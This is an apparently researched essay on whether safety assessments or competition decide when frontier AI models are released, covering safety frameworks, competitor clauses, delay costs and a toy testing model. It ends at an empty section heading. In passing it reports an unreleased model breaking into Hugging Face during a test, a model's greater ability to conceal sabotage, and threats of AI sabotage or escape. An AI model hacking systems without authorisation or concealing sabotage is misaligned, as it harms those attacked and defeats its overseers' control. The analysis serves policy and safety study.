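# Do risk assessments or competitors decide when frontier AI models are released?

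## What does it mean for one factor to govern a release date?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. A handful of companies build such models, including Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Before a launch, these companies test whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network, and whether it takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. They also compete for customers, and a company that waits may lose business to one that does not. Sometimes a test result is a reason to wait while a rival's launch is a reason to go ahead. Whether the tests or the competition decides the release date is a question about causes, and answering it requires some knowledge of how a model gets from training to the public.

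### From training to general release

Staff at the company that trained a frontier model are usually the first to use it. This use inside the company, called internal deployment, includes building later models. Researchers and engineers do most of it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, acknowledges that outsiders know little about how companies organise it. Anthropic gave one of the few dated accounts in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published document on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, the first such review it had held before wide internal use, and then opened an early version to staff on 24 February 2026.

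Testing starts before training ends and continues during internal use. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, including dangerous things, and the company's own safety teams run most of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes tests of several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Anthropic then judged the release candidate together with the trend across the earlier snapshots. The evidence includes automated tests, trials that measure how much the model helps people with a dangerous task, and attempts by outside specialists to provoke harmful behaviour. Anthropic may skip the more laborious trials for a model that does not advance the frontier.

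The company uses these results and other evidence to form a risk assessment, a judgement of how likely and how severe harm from the model is. Test scores alone do not determine that judgement. Mythos Preview reached the ceiling of many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so Anthropic relied more on noisy performance trends and the impressions of staff who had used the model. The company then compares its assessment with a threshold in its safety framework, which is its published set of rules for responding to different levels of risk. A threshold is a capability or risk level at which the framework requires further safeguards or a halt.

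A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, monitoring of what users do, or restricted access. Engineers and security staff build the safeguards, and other people then attack them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips searching for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's protections, for its GPT‑5.6 models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in established risk management standards: assess the risk, reduce it if it is too high, assess it again, and release only once it is acceptable. A company that followed these steps strictly would not release a model before finishing them.

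Outside testers usually come in during the last weeks before a release. Before the launch of Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests frontier models) and several private organisations joined internal teams in attacking the model's safeguards for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). How much testers can learn depends on access and time. Some can only send the model requests and read its answers, while others can inspect its internal workings. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the external testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*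 (2026). In one to three weeks, testers can often find only the obvious weaknesses. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's, could also watch how the company handles the results.

The company then decides whether, when, to whom and with which safeguards to release the model. Senior executives normally make this decision, with advice from safety, security, legal and product staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's framework, which gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the framework. If they chose to proceed, they had to inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in who sits on the board. Under the version that Anthropic adopted in February 2026, the Responsible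 Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model changes the company's latest risk report, a periodic written assessment of the risks from all its models and practices.

Many launches now happen in two steps. A limited release gives access only to selected customers or testers, and a general release opens the model to the public or to any paying customer. OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive security work and published its system card without making the model generally available. "The release date" can therefore mean at least two days, and a cause that moved one may not have moved the other.

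### The counterfactual test

A factor governs a release date to the extent that changing the factor would have shifted the date. The relevant change is a different finding in the case of risk assessment and a different action by a rival in the case of competition. Both effects can be measured in days, and they need not add up to any fixed total.

Risk assessments and competitors can therefore both affect the date of a single launch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against hacking. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the same launch as part of an effort to regain the initiative and reports OpenAI's claim to have surpassed Anthropic's best models. A risk finding may have made the launch later than OpenAI first wanted, while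 competition with Anthropic may have kept it earlier than a company without rivals would have chosen.

The test is easy to apply too narrowly. Managers may choose the original target date months ahead because they expect a rival's model in the spring. Competition then helped to set the date, even if nothing the rival does in launch week changes it. Haste can also prevent a company from finding a problem. If it allows one week for outside testing and a serious weakness would have taken four weeks to find, no finding delays the launch, and the record shows that the model passed. In such a case, the relevant comparison is with what longer testing would have found.

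How far a risk assessment governs a release date can also depend on competitors. Some safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax a requirement because of what rivals do. Under such a clause, the same failed test might delay a model's release when the company is well ahead but not when a rival has already launched something similar.

### What a risk assessment can do to a release

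A risk assessment can delay or cancel a release. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems Saachi Jain said, it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Associated Press). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Two months later Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

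An assessment can also determine who gets access to a model and with which safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability, the threshold in its framework for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. It released the model that week with stronger protections and initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI, the finding delayed the release by some weeks.

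A risk finding can change the conditions of a release without changing its date. For example, a company might launch on the planned day but withhold one dangerous function from most users. A finding can have this effect even when no written rule requires it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, though according to a footnote in the system card, the company's safety framework did not require the restriction.

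In its weakest role, the assessment only describes a release the company has already decided on. Staff run the tests and publish the results, but no realistic result would have changed the plan. This is hard to recognise from outside, because a model that passes a test that could have changed the plan leaves much the same record. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports increases in some unwanted behaviours, including a greater ability to conceal sabotage, and states that none reached a level that affected the deployment assessment. The company may have weighed these results and found them tolerable, or it may have made up its mind beforehand. To tell which, an outsider would need to know whether worse results would have changed the plan.

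### Causes that belong to neither side

Some release dates have little to do with risk or competitors. A company may lack the computing capacity to serve everyone who wants the model. For example, OpenAI planned to offer an especially fast version of GPT‑5.6 Sol in July 2026, on hardware from the chip company Cerebras, but only to select customers while it expanded capacity. A product may also be unfinished, perhaps because the billing system does not work yet or the app crashes on older phones.

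Governments can intervene too. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and the company complied by disabling both models for every customer. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic understood the order to be based on a technique for getting past Fable's safeguards, and disagreed that the technique justified a recall. The government's judgement about risk apparently set those dates, contrary to the company's own assessment.

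The GPT‑5.6 preview is harder to classify. OpenAI began with a small group of partners at the US government's request, but it also cited its own uncertainty about the model's risks as a reason for a phased release. It said such government access processes should not become the long-term default, which suggests that the request was at least part of the reason for the limited release.

### An invented launch in March

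A hypothetical company plans to launch a model on 1 March. On 24 February, the classifier meant to block requests for help with hacking fails a test because it lets too many through. A rival launches its own model on 5 March. The company ships on 12 March and announces that it "took the time to get safety right".

At least four histories fit these facts. The table gives the date the company would have released the model if one thing had gone differently.

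| What happened inside the company | Launch if the test had passed | Launch if the rival had stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers needed until 12 March to repair the classifier | 1 March | 12 March |
| Engineers planned to work until 26 March, and managers cut the repair short when the rival launched | 1 March | 26 March |
| Managers heard of the rival's plans in February and waited to see its model before setting a price | 12 March | 1 March |
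| The servers for the launch were not ready until 12 March | 12 March | 12 March |

In the first history, the failed test delayed the launch by eleven days and the rival had no effect on the date. In the second, the test also delayed the launch by eleven days, but the rival moved it to fourteen days before the date the repair alone would have set. In the third, competition made the release later, which is easy to overlook because people usually expect rivalry to speed things up. Outsiders would hear the same announcement from the company in all four histories, but it is true only in the first.

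The repair schedule would be the most useful evidence for telling these histories apart, if it was written before 5 March. A planned end date of 12 March would support the first history, and 26 March would support the second. It would also help to know when managers abandoned the 1 March date and when they first learned of the rival's plans, which may have been weeks before the public did. Server records would confirm or rule out the fourth history.

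If the classifier that shipped on 12 March differs from the February version and passed the same test, the developer repaired it. If the two versions are identical, the failure probably did not cause the wait, unless staff spent those days establishing that the test had raised a false alarm. The classifier may also have passed because managers lowered the pass mark after 5 March. In that case, the rival's launch affected the release date by changing the risk assessment, and a reader who saw only the word "passed" would credit the wrong cause.

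It would also help to know how long the safety team had with the final results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for how companies report chemical and biological evaluations, asks for this figure and treats a few hours or days as a sign of hurried risk management. A team that received the retest results on the evening of 11 March had little chance to change anything on the 12th.

Even with complete records, changing one factor at a time can fail to show which one governed the date. Suppose the repair and the servers were both ready on 12 March and neither could have been ready sooner. If the model had passed its test, the company would still have waited for the servers, and if the servers had come early, it would still have waited for the repair. Each factor therefore appears to have had no effect, although the model would have shipped on 1 March if neither had delayed it. An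 investigator who finds one sufficient cause for a delay therefore has to keep looking for a second. A useful comparison is an earlier launch at which the same company failed a similar test with its servers ready and no rival close behind.

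## What can a risk finding do under the companies' own rules?

If testers conclude that a new model has crossed a threshold, the strictest kind of safety framework leaves little room for opinion about what happens next. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* used this design, borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, as its standard for comparing twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. Under it, a company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measurable sign that its safeguards work. Once the danger reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a set level too. If they cannot, the company pauses development or release until they can.

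A hypothetical company might require its classifier to block 99 percent of requests for hacking help once a model can carry out three of ten test attacks on computer networks. If the model carries out four attacks and the classifier blocks only 97 percent of requests, the company does not release the model. Managers do not have to judge whether 97 percent is close enough or consider a rival's plans for the following week.

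OpenAI's and Anthropic's original rules were closer to this design than their current ones. OpenAI used to promise that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, matched levels of capability with required safeguards. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under either promise, a bad enough finding would have stopped a release unless the company first changed the rule.

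### OpenAI's reviews

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability that could lead to severe harm, including biology and chemistry. Since the April 2025 version, OpenAI has mainly asked whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a dangerous model. It promises stronger requirements to back that standard in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI can therefore sell a highly capable model if its protections are good enough. According to The Decoder, the decision draws on a Capabilities Report, which covers what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the protections and how well they work.

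The difficulty is defining "good enough". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary published online, credits the 2025 version with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. Its main objection is that, for most safeguards, OpenAI did not specify how certain it must be that a protection works before relying on it. Without that, the commentary concludes, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In the invented example, OpenAI would have promised a working classifier without committing to the 99 percent figure.

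In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the decision to two events: the finding about Astra's hacking ability, and a test in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Six weeks later OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes as an aspiration that this documentation be a safety case like those used in aviation, which is a full argument from evidence that the risks are under control.

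By November, OpenAI had described a procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Reviewers consider whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and access. The company's determinations "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group" and overseen by a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This wording does not require either body to approve every release.

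A threshold finding at OpenAI thus leads to a review that the model must pass. The review can delay release, and OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow the pace of releases. Reviewers can also decide that the existing protections are sufficient.

### Anthropic's chain of approval

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, lists four thresholds:

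- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of that kind.
- A company relies on AI systems so heavily, and gives them so much access, that sabotage by them could plausibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe.
- AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in important fields, above all in AI itself.

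None of the four is about hacking as such, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that its framework did not require the restrictions on Mythos Preview.

For each threshold, Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. For new chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers, even well-funded ones, will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to extend its current protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share policy recommendations with governments. The company states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. When this threshold is crossed, the policy does not require Anthropic to hold the model until the strong argument exists.

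The company's specialists assess the risks and draft the risk report. Colleagues look for gaps in it, and the company will usually ask trusted outsiders for comments. As under the earlier version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide, and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The trust can ask for an outside review of a report, but the policy gives neither the trust nor the board a routine veto over a launch. Staff can report suspected breaches to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

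It makes one exception, which applies when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the report. Marginal risk is the danger a company adds to what other companies' models already pose, so the argument is roughly that the company's model may be dangerous but adds little to the existing danger. In such cases, Anthropic must also explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', and how the comparison affected its assessment.

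Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so many launches fall between them. If a new public model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, the company must publish a separate analysis. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant deployment decisions.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Before February 2026, a risk finding had firmer consequences. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if they had passed the threshold and the company had put the required safeguards in place and confirmed that the model did not need stronger ones. Anthropic summarized this rule by saying that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

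Version 3.0 ended that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which each developer's sensible choice depends on what the others do, because the total danger from AI depends on all of them. Anthropic argues that if one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It dropped the pledge because of competition it expected, and did not claim that a particular rival had already forced it to.

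Anthropic's second reason was that it had found lists of specific controls for future capability levels too rigid, because it could not know in advance which tests or protections would matter. It now prefers to describe what kind of argument a developer should be able to make. This would support a more flexible safety requirement, but it does not explain why the requirement should depend on competitors. A company could replace its list of controls with a demand for a strong argument and still promise to wait until it had one.

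Some readers found the new text unclear on whether the company could still stop. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, whether or not the policy requires one. It used that freedom in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The freedom to pause can matter if the people in charge want to use it, but it helps an outsider predict the next release much less than a promise to pause would.

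### Clauses about competitors

Under the competitor clause in its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", subject to four conditions. The company would first have to establish that the risks had really changed. It would also have to tell the public about the change to its requirements, judge that the change adds little to the total danger of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective".

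OpenAI does not specify what "more protective" is compared with in the last condition. The natural reading is "more protective than the rival's", which could still be much less protective than OpenAI's own previous standard. OpenAI also judges whether it has met the conditions. The public acknowledgement is the only condition outsiders could easily check, and it would help explain a release date because it would put the competitor's influence on record.

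OpenAI starts from a requirement and may relax it if a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic has no unconditional requirement to wait and commits to waiting only if its rivals are behind or are careful themselves. Anthropic distinguishes three scenarios.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
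| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Safeguards that reduce risk overall at least as much as those competitors' do | Yes, until it matches them |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

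"Highly capable" here covers only models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace takes more than doubling a year's gain. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the yearly gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. A finding that a model helps with biological weapons does not trigger either of the mandatory delays.

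In the first scenario, both safety work and competitors can affect the release date, because the duty to wait ends when the safety argument is ready or the lead is gone, whichever comes first. If Anthropic crossed the threshold in March, far ahead of everyone, and its safety staff needed until September, a rival catching up in June would end the duty that month. The company could still choose to wait until September, but the policy would no longer require it to.

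The table also doesn't cover the case where one careless rival has a comparable model. Anthropic is then no longer clearly in the lead, and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures, so neither mandatory delay applies. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for dropping the old pledge, so the gap is presumably deliberate. The company writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table does not cover.

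### Is it reasonable to let a rival's conduct count?

The argument for such clauses is that if one company halts alone, someone worse may take the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also believes that a careful company can improve practice elsewhere, since recruits and customers reward its care and rivals then copy it. A company has more of this influence when it is ahead, but Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

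*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that standards could weaken collectively over time because several of the twelve companies it covers measure risk relative to their rivals. Suppose two companies each require safeguards that stop 95 of every 100 attempts at misuse, and a careless newcomer launches a model whose safeguards stop 50. Citing the newcomer, the first company lowers its requirement to 80 and the second lowers its own to 70. The first then cites the second and drops to 75. Each company can truthfully claim at every step to be more protective than the rival it cites, but both requirements end up well below 95.

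Whether a rival's conduct is a good reason also depends on the kind of harm. If a criminal can already use one unguarded model to plan an attack, a second model of the same ability adds little to what the criminal can do. But each new model adds another chance of harm from a model's own unauthorised actions. If two models each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster this way, using both raises the chance of at least one disaster from 2 percent to nearly 4 percent. A rival's earlier release is therefore a much better excuse for risking misuse than for risking a model that escapes control. OpenAI's third condition, on overall risk, would rule out most adjustments in the second case if the company applied it strictly.

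A company that wants to invoke its clause has to judge a rival's safeguards from outside, often within weeks and with a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. When the evidence is uncertain, OpenAI should keep its safeguards in place, because its rules require it to confirm that the risks have changed before relaxing anything, whereas Anthropic is free to go ahead, because a mandatory delay begins only when there is clear or strong evidence.

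The best defence of the clauses is that companies would make such adjustments anyway, and it is better to have them in writing. Anthropic at least made the argument from marginal risk harder to use by requiring two more bodies to approve it. A company with an absolute pledge and a strong rival might quietly redefine the threshold instead, and outsiders would learn less. But this defence works only if the company declares that it is using the clause, because outsiders can't see an adjustment made by reading "sufficient" slightly more generously.

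### How twelve frameworks scored

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have frameworks, and were among the twelve companies in the December 2025 study. Its researchers, from SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. For each score, they gave a quotation from the framework, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions about them.

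Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent. The framework from Cohere, which develops AI models for businesses, scored lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice among the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best of its peers |
|---|---|---|
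| Governing decisions | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which includes the decision to release or hold a model. Most of the companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to important steps like pausing development, and the researchers found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. They credited only four companies with anything like an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic described the role in detail, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned something similar. They did not credit Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or OpenAI. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

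These scores measure what companies have promised, not what they do. A company could hold back a dangerous model without ever having written down who decides, or write an excellent procedure and ignore it. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. Criteria taken from nuclear power and aviation were bound to produce low scores for an industry whose first frameworks date from 2023. The result about vague language is the most useful for the question of release dates, because an outsider could not have predicted from most of these documents what a bad finding would lead to. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, but commitments that say only what the company "may" do are hard to violate.

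Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic's 34 percent was for the framework that still contained the pledge to wait for adequate safeguards. The company replaced that framework two months after the study and revised the replacement four times by July. A new score could be higher or lower, since Anthropic gave up its firmest commitment but added regular risk reports and fuller rules on who must approve them. Anthropic also plans to add a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In May, three months before it announced the rewrite, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices meet new legal requirements and kept the Preparedness Framework as their foundation.

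### What the rules leave to judgement

All twelve companies in the study scored below 25 percent on defining how much residual risk they will tolerate, meaning the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. They tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition. Anthropic's reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but its policy gives no figure for deciding this, so two honest executives could read the same report and disagree.

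Judging whether a safeguard is adequate is no easier. OpenAI's reviewers look for protections that are "sufficient", and Anthropic's recommendations call for a "strong argument". Anthropic warns that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are good enough, but for now the company that wants to release a model also judges the argument for releasing it.

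Even the first step, finding that a model has crossed a threshold, takes judgement. Anthropic has revised its definition of automated AI research more than once and admits that it is hard to apply. In July 2026 it decided that AI tools could make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be without crossing the threshold, if overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress were slowing down. A company can also be wrong about its model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said publicly that when the company's model broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Mandatory monitoring depends less on someone spotting the danger in time, and Constantin reports that it is now required for reinforcement learning on all models at or above a certain level of capability, even though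 it adds about 20 percent to the computing cost.

The companies' rules constrain timing least of all. Anthropic's policy sets deadlines for publishing reports but no minimum time between the last test result and a launch. When Anthropic uses outside reviewers, they get the risk report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board and the trust see the report, and that it may later require this.

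## Why would competition set the date, and do release dates look as if it does?

The companies' frameworks say little about how much time must pass between a model's last test and its launch, so anything that makes waiting expensive can affect the date. Anthropic described its costs in detail in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026. A prospectus tells investors how a company that plans to sell shares to the public makes money and what could go wrong.

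### What a week of waiting costs

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. A customer who moves to a rival therefore stops paying almost at once. Five customers brought in about a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Anthropic warned that some large customers could cut their spending or leave. Many of the largest customers have no long-term contract, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish article based on Reuters' reading of an earlier draft of the prospectus.

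Anthropic also told investors that new models increase usage and therefore revenue. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. But customers who switched from an old Claude model to a new one might have kept paying for the old one if the new one had come a month later, so a delay wouldn't necessarily lose Anthropic 80 percent of its revenue.

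Anthropic's revenue growth gives a rough range for the cost of delaying a release by one week. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If new models caused all of that $5.4 billion increase, and a one-week delay would have pushed it all back by a week, the delay would have cost one-thirteenth of the increase, or about $415 million in revenue over the 13-week quarter. The lost profit would be smaller, because the company would also have spent less on serving customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus, cites an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, which would put the lost profit at about $46 million.

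The margin probably understates the loss, because Anthropic owes much of its computing bill whether or not customers use the machines. By 30 September it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. The growth assumption overstates the loss if customers would have bought more of the older models anyway. The public figures don't allow an estimate much more precise than tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a week.

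Releasing a model early also helps less if customers dislike it. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145 percent to 45 percent between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to users' dislike of several Claude Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra, but also notes claims that usage dips in that season anyway.

The effect of a delay on staffing is harder to estimate, and haste may drive people away. Amodei has argued that being careful helps a company recruit. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, writing that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. One resignation does not establish a trend, and some engineers presumably prefer to work wherever the best model is. Still, a company that considers only the customers it would lose by waiting ignores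 the possible effect on its staff.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that do without them, according to Yeni Şafak. It also said that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it could not guarantee its safeguards would be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, new models might arrive too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports.

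Anthropic also has commercial reasons to be careful. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes its warning that some abilities may be discovered only after launch, and that it might then have to withdraw, retrain or modify a model "at significant expense". Anthropic also told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and finances, and that it expects the market to reward trustworthy systems. Even a company with no concern for the public would do some testing for these reasons.

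These statements are weak evidence about any particular launch. Companies about to sell shares commonly list every danger they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, partly because investors can sue over a risk the company left out. In its sentence about slower capability gains, Anthropic describes something that could happen and names no model that came out sooner because of it. The revenue figures are more useful, since a company has much less room to be vague about them.

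A delay also matters more when companies lose the lead quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT‑4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder reports that after another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by July 2026, and a model typically stayed on top for about seven weeks. A six-week delay, such as the one Anthropic announced in November 2026, could use up nearly all of a typical lead.

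However, some of the models counted displaced an older model from the same company. OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 Pro outscored GPT‑5.4 Pro, which the company had released seven weeks earlier. The differences at the top can also be tiny. GPT‑5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, each with a margin of error of several points. Few customers would notice a gap that small, though it may still attract press coverage.

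### When would a company stop testing?

A simple invented example shows how these pressures could set a release date. Suppose a finished AI model has a probability p₀ of causing a disaster if the company releases it untested. Each week of testing and repair removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk, so after t weeks the probability is p₀·e^(−kt), where k is the rate at which the work reduces the risk. The disaster would do H dollars of harm, and the company would bear a share θ of it through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs. Each week of delay costs the company r dollars.

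A company that cares only about its own money keeps testing for as long as another week saves it more than r. The saving shrinks as the risk does, and the two are equal after

T = (1/k) · ln(θ·H·p₀·k / r)

weeks. If the formula gives a negative number, even the first week is not worth its cost, and the company releases at once.

Suppose p₀ = 5 percent, H = $100 billion and k = 0.2, so the remaining risk halves about every 3.5 weeks. A company that would bear a tenth of the harm expects the first week of testing to save it about $100 million. If delay costs $50 million a week, the company tests for about 3.5 weeks, until the weekly saving has fallen to $50 million.

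| Share of the harm the company bears | Cost of a week's delay | Weeks of testing | Risk at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 million | 3.5 | 2.5% |
| 100% | $50 million | 15 | 0.25% |
| 10% | $100 million | 0 | 5% |
| 20% | $100 million | 3.5 | 2.5% |
| 100% | $500 million | 3.5 | 2.5% |

Only the ratio of θ to r affects the release date, so an outsider cannot infer either one from it. A company that tests for 3.5 weeks might expect to pay for a tenth of any disaster and face mild competition, or it might expect to pay for all of it and face ten times the commercial pressure.

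In this model, risk findings and rivals affect the release date by comparable amounts. If testers discover that the initial risk is 10 percent instead of 5, the company tests for 3.5 weeks longer. If a rival's launch doubles the weekly cost of delay, it tests for 3.5 weeks less. When both happen, the release date doesn't change, and outsiders who see a launch on schedule might conclude that neither had mattered.

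None of these numbers is an estimate of a real company's position. Real testing rarely removes risk at a steady rate, since a team may find nothing for a month and then find a flaw that takes two months to fix. The share θ is especially doubtful because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of harm would bear at most a tenth of it, however strict the courts were. The incentive to test is therefore weakest, relative to the harm, for the largest disasters.

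### Two models of a race

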